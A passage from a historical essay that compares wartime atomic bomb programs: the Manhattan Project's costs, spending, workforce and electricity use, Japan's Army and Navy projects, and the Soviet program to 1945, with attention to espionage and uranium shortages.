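| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
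| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

The special materials were mostly uranium, along with purified graphite and fluorine. About 90 percent of the money went to obtaining fissile material, if that includes these materials and the heavy water plants as well as Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos, the subject of most popular accounts, received 4 percent.

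Nearly three quarters of the total went on plant and about a quarter on operation. Hewlett and Anderson did not define the two categories. Wellerstein guesses that plant covers construction and other one-off costs, while operation covers running costs such as labor and electricity. Plant must include more than buildings, since it takes in 91 percent of research and development. Through the end of 1945, the big sites cost more to build than to run. Hanford, for example, cost $340 million to build and only $50 million to run.

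The cost of a single bomb is hard to state because most of the money bought factories that could go on producing. Brookings divides the wartime total by four, for the three bombs that exploded and a fourth that was never used, and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices, or about $440 million at the time. Wellerstein found that nobody at the time kept track of what one more bomb would cost. Groves also had little interest in economizing. After the July 1945 test, Robert Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium in Little Boy into several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

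### Spending by year, and why the totals differ

Hewlett and Anderson also gave monthly figures, which a commenter copied out under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The project spent $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945. Monthly spending grew fastest in 1943, from $2 million in January to $68 million in November, and peaked at $111 million in August 1944.

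By the end of 1944 the project had spent $1.3 billion, about three quarters of its wartime total, but it did not yet have enough material for one bomb.

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was nearly nine times as high. Secrecy made the increase easier to get through Congress. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department open-ended funding while knowing almost nothing about the project.

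Histories give totals that range from under $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion, mainly because they stop counting at different dates.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | Monthly spending to the end of August 1945 |
| $1.83 billion | The same, plus $76 million for bombers and aircrew |
| $1.89 billion | The breakdown by site, to the end of 1945 |
| $1.91 billion | Monthly spending to the end of 1945 |
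| $2.19 billion | Monthly spending to the end of 1946 |

Gosling writes that Groves had spent about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the project didn't reach that total until the end of 1946.

The $76 million is for Silverplate, an Army Air Forces project that modified 46 B-29 bombers and trained the crews who dropped the bombs. Ord adds it to the monthly spending to get his total of $1.83 billion. The $76 million may be too high, because Brookings lists it on a page of figures in 1996 dollars. If that heading applies, Silverplate cost about $7 million at the time. The difference is 4 percent of the total, too little to affect the comparisons below.

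Converting the cost into modern money adds more uncertainty because sources use different price indexes. Brookings converts $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, a factor of 11.4. The Congressional Research Service converts $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 prices, a factor of only 10, although prices rose considerably between 1996 and 2008. Wellerstein, who adjusts by the cost of production-line labor, gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Each index is defensible for some purpose, but the project's share of the economy at the time is a better measure of the burden.

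### What share of the economy and the war it took

American GDP in 1944 was about $220 billion. The project spent $939 million that year, a little over 0.4 percent of GDP, and its whole wartime cost of $1.83 billion was about 0.8 percent of 1944 GDP. Ord also writes that the program was using "about a two-thousandth of GDP" (0.05 percent) at its peak, but he seems to have divided one month's spending by a full year's GDP. Spending in August 1944 was about 0.6 percent of that month's GDP.

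The Congressional Research Service compares the project with Apollo, the American program to land people on the Moon. Each took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. Apollo lasted 14 fiscal years and cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, against $22 billion for the bomb. The United States could spend the same peak share of GDP on a much longer program in peacetime, which is good evidence that the bomb did not strain the country's finances. In its peak year the bomb project took only 1 percent of federal spending, compared with 2.2 percent for Apollo, because the wartime government was spending so much on everything else.

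By Ord's figures, the war cost the United States about $296 billion, of which the bomb accounted for 0.6 percent. The war cost about $216 million a day over the 45 months from December 1941 to August 1945, so the bomb program cost as much as between eight and nine days of fighting, which Ord rounds to nine.

The cost looks much larger when compared with spending on other kinds of weapon. Most of the figures below come from the Army Service Forces' *Statistical Review*, which summarizes what the Army's supply organization bought between January 1942 and August 1945.

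| Item | Cost | Multiple of the bomb program |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | $5.66 billion | 3.1 |
| Artillery, without shells | $3.33 billion | 1.8 |
| B-29 bomber program | about $3 billion | 1.6 |
| Bombs, mines and grenades | $2.79 billion | 1.5 |
| Ammunition for small arms | $2.39 billion | 1.3 |
| Small arms | $2.17 billion | 1.2 |
| Atomic bomb program | $1.83 billion | 1.0 |

The comparison is approximate, because the Army valued its purchases at standard prices instead of what it had paid. The B-29 figure comes from a history of the project published by the Veterans Breakfast Club, an American veterans' organization, and covers research as well as production. Wellerstein multiplies 3,970 aircraft by about $640,000 each and gets $2.5 billion, excluding development costs.

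The United States spent about two thirds as much on the atomic bomb as on all the Army's ordinary bombs, mines and grenades. This was an extraordinary sum for a weapon that nobody had tested until three weeks before its first use, but the country could easily afford it while also paying for the B-29. If the bomb had failed, the loss would have been painful for the officials who had approved it but would hardly have changed the course of the war.

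These shares of total spending understate how heavily the project drew on the construction industry. The Veterans Breakfast Club's history repeats an estimate that the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel in 1943. Its share could be that high, even though it took less than 1 percent of war spending, because most of the Army's other building was already finished. According to the Army Service Forces, the Army had completed almost $8 billion of war construction in the United States by the end of 1942 and added only about $2.7 billion by August 1945. The Manhattan Project spent $1.4 billion on plant, nearly all of it after 1942. The Army's total may or may not include the bomb plants, and plant costs include machinery as well as buildings. Even so, the project must have been one of the largest users of construction labor and steel in the second half of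 the war.

### The electricity error

Many accounts say Oak Ridge used a seventh of the electricity in the United States. The claim goes back to the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief aide. A Department of Energy booklet repeated it, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a web page about a roadside exhibit, still quoted it in December 2024.

In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked the claim against the records. Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked in August 1945, at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The country generated an average of 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year between 1943 and 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month, so Oak Ridge's peak use was about 0.9 percent of average monthly generation.

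Oak Ridge also could not have received a seventh of the country's electricity. That would have required about 4,400 megawatts, and the site's power lines could deliver at most 310. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied the site, had only about 2,500 megawatts of generating capacity at the end of the war. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA power, since 310 megawatts is about an eighth of the agency's capacity.

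The mistake still affects arguments about what a national emergency program could do. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that factories making protein from natural gas could feed the United States with about 6 percent of its electricity. It cites the Manhattan Project's supposed 14 percent as a precedent for a national project taking such a large share. But the factories would need more than six times the share that Oak Ridge actually used.

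The Y-12 plant alone used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from November 1943 to July 1945, roughly 100 times the energy that Little Boy released.

### The workforce

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, about one in every 500 American workers. That figure excludes several thousand military personnel. The project had barely existed outside laboratories less than two years earlier.

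Many more people than that worked on the bomb at some point, because turnover was high. An average of 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left each month, so keeping 100 jobs filled for a year took about 240 new hires. At Oak Ridge, the monthly rate was 17 percent for construction workers and 6.6 percent for the people who ran the plants. At Hanford, three workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. About a quarter of those who resigned cited illness, 13 percent blamed working conditions, and only 2 percent complained about wages.

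Wellerstein used these figures to estimate how many people it took to make the bombs. Army records show about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and he found that a constant monthly turnover of 17 percent roughly reproduced that total. He then subtracted the hires made after August 1945, which left about 485,000, or close to 1 percent of the civilian labor force. His estimate may be somewhat high because it counts anyone hired twice as two people, and because turnover at some sites rose sharply after the war.

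Ord calculates that the project took about 220,000 person-years of work. If 485,000 people did that work, they stayed for five or six months on average. The project was therefore constantly training newcomers, in factories that were also new.

Groves could not solve this by paying more, because the government controlled wages to hold down inflation. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, described its other ways of getting workers in its own history of personnel. It was the first employer to benefit from manpower priorities, under which the federal employment service sent job seekers to a favored employer before offering them other jobs. It borrowed electricians from other companies for 90 days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the government forced other firms to release theirs, even if they protested that their own war work was urgent.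 Anyone who quit while the project still needed them could, in principle, be barred from other work for 60 days.

To build the plants in 1943 and 1944, Groves needed both a large budget and the authority to take labor from other war industries. His top priority rating gave him that authority. The cost in dollars leaves out the work that the machinists and electricians he took would otherwise have done.

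### Scientists

Nobody counted the project's scientists carefully. Ord reports an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Even all 10,000 would be only about 2 percent of everyone who worked on the bomb. The top of the range looks too high, because it would put as many as 5,000 scientists in a town of about 6,000 residents. Perhaps the estimate includes technicians.

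Patents give another rough measure of the scientific work. By the end of 1946, according to Wellerstein, the project's patent office had recorded 5,600 inventions. It had filed secret applications for 1,250 of them, equal to about 1.5 percent of all U.S. patent applications that year.

The Manhattan District could recruit tens of thousands of laborers, but it had to bargain with scientists. According to its history, they often demanded higher salaries than it thought justified, and it paid them because the project could not succeed without them. Ord explains that physicists were scarce because radar and other war projects also needed them and training one takes years. Ord attributes the larger American supply partly to the country's many well-funded universities and partly to Hitler having driven so many Jewish scientists out of Europe. A larger appropriation in 1942 could not have created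 either advantage.

Los Alamos and all the other research together cost about $144 million, less than two months of the project's spending in 1944, so the project could easily have paid for more research.

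## Japan, 1940 to 1945: the Army's Ni-Go and the Navy's F-Go

Japan had two atomic bomb projects. The Army's Ni-Go was at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo, and the Navy's F-Go was at Kyoto Imperial University. Neither had measurably enriched any uranium by the end of the war.

Japan had good nuclear physicists. Yoshio Nishina, who led Ni-Go, had worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, and in 1937 he built the first cyclotron outside the United States. Bunsaku Arakatsu, who led F-Go, began studying fission as soon as he heard of it. *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima* (1982), by his colleague Sakae Shimizu, reports that ten months later Arakatsu's laboratory published a measurement of 2.6 neutrons per fission.

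| | Ni-Go (Army, Tokyo) | F-Go (Navy, Kyoto) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | April 1941 | 1942 |
| Type of bomb studied | Slow neutrons, uranium enriched to 10 percent | Fast neutrons, nearly pure uranium-235 |
| Enrichment method | Thermal diffusion | Centrifuge |
| Core staff | Nishina and a few researchers, later with Army personnel | Arakatsu, two staff physicists and a few students |
| Known budget | — | 600,000 yen in 1943 |
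| Apparatus | One separating column, about 5 meters high | An unfinished cyclotron; no centrifuge |
| Furthest point | Six runs with no detectable enrichment | Basic design of a centrifuge |
| Ended | May 15, 1945 | July 21, 1945 |

### How each service came to have a project

In mid-1940 Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, head of the Army's aviation research institute, met Nishina by chance on a commuter train. Nishina told him he was ready to start experiments toward a bomb, according to the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki's *日本における戦時核開発と原爆投下の衝撃*, a chapter on Japan's wartime nuclear research. Yasuda asked one of his officers, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, to look into it. Suzuki reported in October that a bomb was possible, though uranium supply already looked like a crucial problem, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016). In April 1941 Yasuda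 formally commissioned RIKEN to study how to make one. Japan was not late to start, since Roosevelt did not tell Bush to go as fast as possible on research until October 1941.

The Navy's interest came from its own engineers. Captain Yoji Ito, who developed radar at the Navy's technical research institute, proposed a study of nuclear physics in March 1942. In June the Navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet commander, told the institute's staff that Japan could not last a year with conventional weapons and asked for something revolutionary. Ito suggested atomic energy and a death ray, then asked Nishina to chair a committee of physicists.

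Mitsui, another naval engineer in a different branch, had heard a lecture in May 1942 on uranium-235 as a "super-explosive". The Navy had arranged the lecture after noticing an article in a German explosives journal about American research. Mitsui's branch commissioned Arakatsu later that year. The Navy now had two inquiries, and the chairman of one was already working for the Army.

### The Navy committee's judgment

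Nishina's committee met roughly once a month from July 1942 to March 1943. It concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. It thought Japan would need ten years.

This forecast was based on very little work. By Yamazaki's account, Nishina explained at the second meeting that a chain reaction would require enrichment, and the committee then did not take up uranium again until its last meeting, on March 6, 1943. At the outset, Nishina had asked Ito not to limit the committee to nuclear physics. KAKEN's *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia* describes minutes, found by Yamazaki's research group, which suggest that a strong objection from the elderly physicist Hantaro Nagaoka also influenced the verdict.

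The committee was probably right about Japan but wrong about the United States, which tested a bomb 28 months later. It could not have known that Roosevelt had just approved $500 million for plants. Ito's institute lost interest, and some of the physicists moved to the death ray. Arakatsu's project continued because a different part of the Navy was paying for it.

### Ni-Go: a mistaken bomb and a single column

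By early 1943 Nishina had set up a uranium group at RIKEN. Hidehiko Tamaki did the theory. Masa Takeuchi, who had been studying cosmic rays, built the enrichment apparatus, and Kunihiko Kigoshi, a recent chemistry graduate, made the uranium gas for it. That spring the group told the Army that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to 10 percent and would explode with the force of about 18,000 tons of ordinary explosive.

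That was close to the force of the bombs the Americans later dropped, but only by coincidence. Tamaki's calculation was for uranium mixed with water, which slows neutrons, so the "bomb" was a reactor running out of control. *理研の「ウラニウム爆弾」構想* (Yamazaki 2001), a study of the RIKEN concept, reconstructs the calculation and finds that the physicists assumed a very high efficiency. Ten kilograms of the material would have contained one kilogram of uranium-235, which releases the energy of about 17,000 tons of TNT if every nucleus splits. Tamaki's figure therefore implied that practically every nucleus would split. The mixture would have burst its container and stopped the reaction long before then. Frisch and Peierls had avoided this problem in 1940 by relying on fast neutrons.

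The Army responded to the estimate by giving the project its highest priority. Yasuda, by then head of Army aviation, won over the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, and in September 1943 promised RIKEN first call on materials. Popp and colleagues attribute the lack of a German bomb program to the lack of such an estimate. The Japanese case complicates that explanation, because the Army had an estimate, though a wrong one, and still built no factory.

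The priority helped Takeuchi finish his column in November 1943. The column was meant to separate uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, the method the American S-50 plant used. British and German scientists had both given up on thermal diffusion with uranium gas in 1941, but the Japanese did not know that. RIKEN was aiming for 10 percent enrichment with one column. S-50, which used a liquid instead of a gas, had more than 2,000 columns and enriched uranium only slightly.

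Kigoshi took until January 1944 to make a uranium crystal the size of a grain of rice, and uneven heating delayed the first run until July 20. By early 1945 the group had made six runs, each with 450 grams of the gas. In total, the gas contained only about 13 grams of uranium-235, so even perfect separation would have produced about a seventy-fifth of what RIKEN thought a bomb needed.

Early on April 14, 1945, fire from an American air raid destroyed the building and the column. Shapley (1978), in *Nuclear Weapons History*, based partly on Takeuchi's diary, writes that this loss made the scientists give up. Yamazaki's dates suggest that the raid mattered less. Measurements earlier that year had shown no enrichment, and on May 10 Nishina tested the surviving samples and again found no difference between uranium that had been through the column and uranium that had not. He ended the project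 five days later, two months before the New Mexico test. The Army agreed, reasoning in its report that the enemy would not be able to use the energy of uranium for some time either.

### F-Go: better physics and no machine

Arakatsu's group, which worked for the Navy, had a sounder idea of how a bomb would work than the Army's physicists did. At Arakatsu's request, the theorist Minoru Kobayashi tried to calculate the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235 with fast neutrons, the kind of reaction that Little Boy used. But the Army had the only separation column and priority for materials.

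Kyoto had very few people to follow this up. Shimizu recalled that the Army and Navy had called up two active members of the laboratory when the war began, leaving him, one other staff physicist and a few students. Hideki Yukawa, who later won Japan's first Nobel Prize, and other professors joined a research committee supported by the Navy. Most of them lacked the money and material to carry out their plans, though one made pure uranium powder.

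Shapley gives the Navy's grant for 1943 as 600,000 yen, or about $140,000 at the last prewar exchange rate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the initial funding, in 1942 and 1943, at less than $80,000. Even the larger sum is about what the Manhattan Project spent in an hour in August 1944. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Was Japan trying to develop an atomic bomb?* (2007) puts Japan's total spending at one four-hundredth of America's. That would be almost $5 million, which is slightly more than the estimates for Germany and far more than the Navy's grant. Most of it must therefore have been spent outside the Kyoto project, and some may have gone on the Army's search for ore.

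The Kyoto group knew that RIKEN was working on thermal diffusion, so it chose the centrifuge. The South China Morning Post (2015) reported that three of Shimizu's notebooks had been found at Kyoto University in 2015, with calculations dated October and November 1944. Inverse gives their title as "Ultracentrifugal Separation". The Los Angeles Times (2015) described centrifuge drawings from the same university, dated March 1945. These papers support Shimizu's 1982 account that the group completed a basic design a few months before the end of the war but never built it because air raids had destroyed nearly all the industry that could have made it.

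On July 21, 1945, five days after the Americans tested their first bomb, Arakatsu and his colleagues met naval officers at a hotel on Lake Biwa. The officers told them that nothing could be done without uranium ore, and F-Go ended with that meeting.

### What the Kuroda papers contain

The best surviving record of Ni-Go is about 23 pages of handwritten notes on meetings between Nishina and the Army in 1943 and 1944. The chemist Kazuo Kuroda took them to the United States in 1949, and his widow returned them to RIKEN in 2002.

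Rider, Hehl and Injerd (2017), in *The "Kuroda Papers"*, a translation with commentary, found no weapon design in the pages, although *Physics Today* reported that the pages include diagrams of a weak atomic bomb. The only drawings they found were of the column and of the process for making uranium gas. They believe historians have underestimated the Japanese program, so they had good reason to point out a weapon design if they had found one. They also report that Kuroda sometimes corrected the pages in front of his students, which makes the details less reliable.

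The RIKEN group had estimated an amount of material and an explosive force, then designed laboratory equipment to begin enriching uranium. The notes contain no plan for turning that uranium into a weapon. Some of the Army's questions were very basic. Major General Nobuuji, Nishina's liaison, asked why the Army should not use 10 kilograms of conventional explosive instead if a bomb needed 10 kilograms of uranium. Nishina replied, "That's nonsense."

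### Why both projects stayed small

*Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares the performance, motives and institutional support of scientists in the two countries. In Japan the support was badly organized even where it was generous. According to *戦時末期における文部省の戦時科学政策* (Kawamura, 2007), a study of wartime science policy, the government began organizing university scientists for weapons research only in August 1943. Britain and the United States had done so around 1940.

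The Army and Navy hardly cooperated. The Kuroda papers record that the Army told the Navy about the meeting of July 2, 1943, but received no reply. They list no naval officer at any of the meetings. A merger would have combined Kobayashi's fast-neutron work with Takeuchi's apparatus, but it would not have produced a working enrichment method.

Takeuchi's choice of method depended partly on who was available. According to Shapley's summary of his diary, he dropped electromagnetic separation because the physicist who had developed such a method had moved to another university. Another colleague had already built a small glass thermal diffusion column, but nobody assigned him to the project, so Takeuchi started from scratch. The Americans also misjudged which method would work best, but they were building several.

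Even a larger effort would have failed for lack of uranium. Yamazaki estimates that all the uranium in Japanese territory came to about a ton at most, containing only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. A full-scale plant might also have run short of electricity, but neither project got far enough for that to matter. The ore shortage explains why Japan could not have built a bomb, but it doesn't explain the slow research as well, because the research used little uranium. RIKEN put less than 3 kilograms of uranium gas through its column.

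The scientists may not have been trying very hard. Arakatsu said after the war that he had accepted the work to keep talented young researchers from being sent to the front. When his assistant professor told a naval officer that a bomb could not be ready in time, the officer answered that it could be used in the next war. Nishina told Kigoshi that working on uranium would keep him out of the fighting, and that they would work slowly. Some historians also suspect that Nishina used the project to pay for his cyclotrons.

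Many of these statements date from after the defeat, when scientists had good reason to play down their enthusiasm. But the project did protect scientists. The political police arrested the physicist Mitsuo Taketani, a leftist, in May 1944 and released him because he was taking part in Ni-Go. Yoichi Yamamoto, an Army officer who had searched for uranium, later accused Nishina and others of exploiting the war for research money and exemption from service.

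Shapley is skeptical of the scientists' claims because they kept the work going when they could easily have ended it, such as after the Navy committee's report. They would also have done this if they needed the project to keep their laboratories open. Nishina's attitude seems to have changed. Just after Pearl Harbor he urged Japanese scientists to concentrate on basic research, but a year later, with the war going badly, he told his staff they had to do work useful to the country. He died in 1951 without explaining himself, and historians still disagree about him.

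### The claim of a test in Korea

In October 1946 the journalist David Snell reported in the *Atlanta Constitution* that Japan had exploded an atomic device on August 12, 1945, off Hungnam, in what is now North Korea. His only source was a Japanese officer whom he identified by a pseudonym. Robert Wilcox's book *Japan's Secret War* revived the story and cited American intelligence documents about rumors of atomic research at Hungnam.

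The Los Angeles Times article *New Details Emerge About Japan’s Wartime A-Bomb Program* (1997) reports that American investigators questioned Japanese witnesses again after Snell's article, and that at least two said the Hungnam plant had nothing to do with atomic research. The historian Akira Yamada pointed out that no document supports the story and no participant came forward, although other secret Japanese weapons research came to light. Walter Grunden also questions the claim in a book on Japan's secret weapons, according to the History News Network.

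The strongest reason to reject the story is that Japan lacked the material for a bomb. Making it would have required an enrichment industry or large reactors, and Robert Furman, who searched Japan for the Manhattan Project after the war, found nothing remotely on the scale of Oak Ridge. Shapley also repeats an account that officials summoned Nishina the morning after Hiroshima and asked whether Japan could have a bomb in six months. They would hardly have asked that if Japan had been five days away from testing one.

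## The Soviet Union, 1942 to August 1945: a small laboratory short of uranium

The Soviet Union ended the war with no working pile and no enrichment plant, so its facilities were not far ahead of Japan's. But Japan's physicists could only guess at what the Americans were doing, while Soviet agents had been sending British and American secrets to Moscow since the autumn of 1941. Joseph Stalin and his ministers had good evidence that a bomb was possible and that the Americans were building one, but they kept the work at laboratory scale until after Hiroshima.

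### Before the invasion

Most of the scientists who later led the program came from Abram Ioffe's institute in Leningrad, where Igor Kurchatov headed the nuclear physicists. In 1940 two of Kurchatov's students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause. Four years later the same effect in plutonium forced Los Alamos to abandon its gun-type design for a plutonium bomb.

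Two other physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet program, describes their last prewar paper in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Zeldovich and Khariton put the critical mass of a bomb at 10 kilograms, close to the 11 kilograms that the MAUD Committee specified in the same year, but the war prevented the paper's publication. They had started from an article by Rudolf Peierls, who also built on it in his memorandum with Otto Frisch.

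The Soviet program was weakest in materials. The Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission in July 1940. According to Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2002), its proposed program included prospecting for uranium and developing ways to separate isotopes. Little came of this before Germany invaded on June 22, 1941. Builders in Leningrad finished what was then Europe's largest cyclotron on the same day, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), a history by staff of the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's wartime laboratory.

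Nuclear research then largely stopped. Many physicists went to the front, and Kurchatov spent the first months of the war protecting Black Sea ships from magnetic mines. Petrzhak later claimed that without the war Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. This seems too optimistic, because they had nowhere near enough uranium for a pile.

### A year of unused intelligence

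The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviets. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and most foreign intelligence, did nothing with it. Holloway says Beria suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies seemed too good. *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023), a study of the published archive documents, gives a different reason. One of Beria's officials had proposed a commission of scientists to consider military uses of atomic energy, and Beria shelved the idea because he feared trouble with Britain.

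The secrecy also kept the reports from the people who could have judged them. In May 1942 military intelligence, a separate service, began asking the Academy of Sciences whether foreign work on a bomb was credible. The Academy replied that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad and thought military use during the war unlikely.

Flerov, by then in the air force, had reached the opposite conclusion without any secret documents. He noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred that the work had gone secret, and wrote to officials and Stalin to urge a new start. Zhang describes a letter with this argument that reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, in autumn 1942, but names the writer as G. N. Krylov, probably a slip for G. N. Flerov.

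Kaftanov already had a captured German notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb. He and Ioffe drafted an order, and Stalin signed it on September 28, 1942. Beria had prepared a summary of the foreign research in March, but it went to Stalin only on October 6. Evidence about Germany therefore probably did more to restart the work than the MAUD report, although Zhang thinks Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, already knew something of the British and American projects.

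### The orders and what they provided

Stalin signed his first order 11 days after the US Army put General Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. That order and most of the later ones came from the State Defense Committee, the small group through which Stalin ran the war.

| Date | Order | How the work stood |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 1942 | Resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel is possible | Most tasks late by February |
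| February 11, 1943 | Kurchatov to lead; key staff to move from Kazan to Moscow | Kurchatov reported on July 30 |
| April 12, 1943 | Academy of Sciences to set up Laboratory No. 2 | First ten people moved in August |
| April 8, 1944 | Work plan and 4 million rubles for the year | About 100 staff; cyclotron running from September |
| December 3, 1944 | Beria to oversee uranium work | In May 1945, a request for 400 more people |
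| August 20, 1945 | Build an atomic industry and a bomb | No pile yet |

The 1942 order, which Kovalchuk and colleagues call a strategic decision to develop the atomic project, required only a feasibility report, a laboratory and enough uranium-235 for physical research. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published it as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), although the committee was Soviet. A progress report to Molotov in February 1943, *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (1943), shows that even this limited work was behind schedule. The engineers had only a design for the thermal diffusion apparatus that was due on January 1, and they had delivered the plans for a centrifuge about two months late.

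Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Kurchatov began with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, 500 kilograms of nonferrous metals, 6 tons of steel, two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments and 500 square meters of space. Their source is the September order, so at least some of this had probably been promised but not yet delivered. According to the February report, the metals and both lathes had not arrived because the Academy had never sent in the request forms.

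By January 1944 Laboratory No. 2 had about 100 people, including support staff. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) counts only about 20 physicists in the wartime program. At the official rate of 5.3 rubles to the dollar, the laboratory's 4 million rubles for 1944 came to about $750,000, roughly what the Manhattan Project spent in seven hours that year. The comparison is rough because the official rate had little to do with prices, and because other ministries were responsible for producing uranium and graphite.

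These archive figures are useful, but Kovalchuk and colleagues are less reliable on the American program. They date the Manhattan Project from the summer of 1940, two years too early, and put its cost at about $200 billion in today's money, several times what the usual conversions give.

### What espionage changed

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. The MAUD report impressed him as the work of very good physicists, and it made a bomb look much more feasible than he had thought. On November 27 he told Molotov that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of uranium research.

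The documents changed his plans for both the pile and the bomb. Before the war, by Zhang's account, Soviet physicists had settled on a pile of enriched uranium and ordinary water, so they would have had to solve isotope separation before building even an experimental pile. In the first half of 1943, agents reported that natural uranium would work with graphite or heavy water, and that Enrico Fermi's graphite pile in Chicago had run. The reports also described plutonium, so the uranium-238 that Soviet physicists had considered useless now offered a route to a bomb without enrichment.

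Kurchatov had learned from espionage how to avoid having to separate uranium isotopes, but a pile of natural uranium needs a great deal of uranium. On July 30, 1943, he reported to Molotov that the country should accumulate 100 tons of it in 1944 and 1945, 5,000 times the 20 kilograms on his starting list. The order of April 1944 called for a pilot plant to make 500 kilograms of uranium metal that year, less than a tenth of the metal in Fermi's pile.

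Kruglov writes that by mid-1943 Kurchatov had reviewed 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium. Some of the agents' reports were wrong. In January 1943 they reported that the Americans had built a diffusion plant that made a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, when construction of K-25 had not begun. That July they reported that centrifuges had given the best results in America, eight months after the Americans had dropped them. Kurchatov's staff had to check the claims by calculation and experiment, often without knowing their source. Kurchatov could show documents to a few senior colleagues, but he usually presented the stolen ideas as his own suggestions, which earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

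The most detailed material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He described implosion and explained why a gun would not work with plutonium. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves at the time, because they had no plutonium to measure. Their cyclotron, built partly from equipment brought out of Leningrad, did not start up until September 25, 1944, and then made barely enough plutonium for the first chemical studies.

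Estimates of the time that espionage saved differ by a factor of about six:

- Kovalchuk and colleagues say about a year.
- The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says six months to two years.
- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book of that name, says that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, roughly two or three years after its actual first test in 1949.

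These are informed guesses, and some of those who have argued about the subject had a stake in the answer. After the Soviet collapse, the KGB claimed its spies had produced the bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that Khariton and his fellow bomb designer Yuri Smirnov wholly rejected this claim. Holloway's position is more convincing than either extreme. He thinks the intelligence was very important, but that only a country with strong physicists could have used it, and that those physicists would have built the bomb more slowly without it.

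All three estimates also concern a bomb built after Stalin had made it his top priority. During the war the intelligence could save little time, because the Soviets could not use most of it without uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet searchers found in Germany in 1945 brought the first pile forward by a year. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit all the spying with saving the same amount of time.

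### Kurchatov's letter to Beria

In September 1944 Kurchatov spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence. His *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1944), written to Beria on September 29, described a concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad on a scale new to world science. At home, he wrote, the situation "remains completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues print, he explained that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, that his laboratory lacked equipment, and that other organizations were making little progress because nobody was in overall charge and they underestimated the problem. He asked Beria to organize an effort worthy of a great state.

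Beria took over the uranium work in December, and Holloway thinks it moved faster after that. But the scale hardly changed. In May 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, when the Manhattan Project had more than a hundred times as many.

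### Why the leadership did not act

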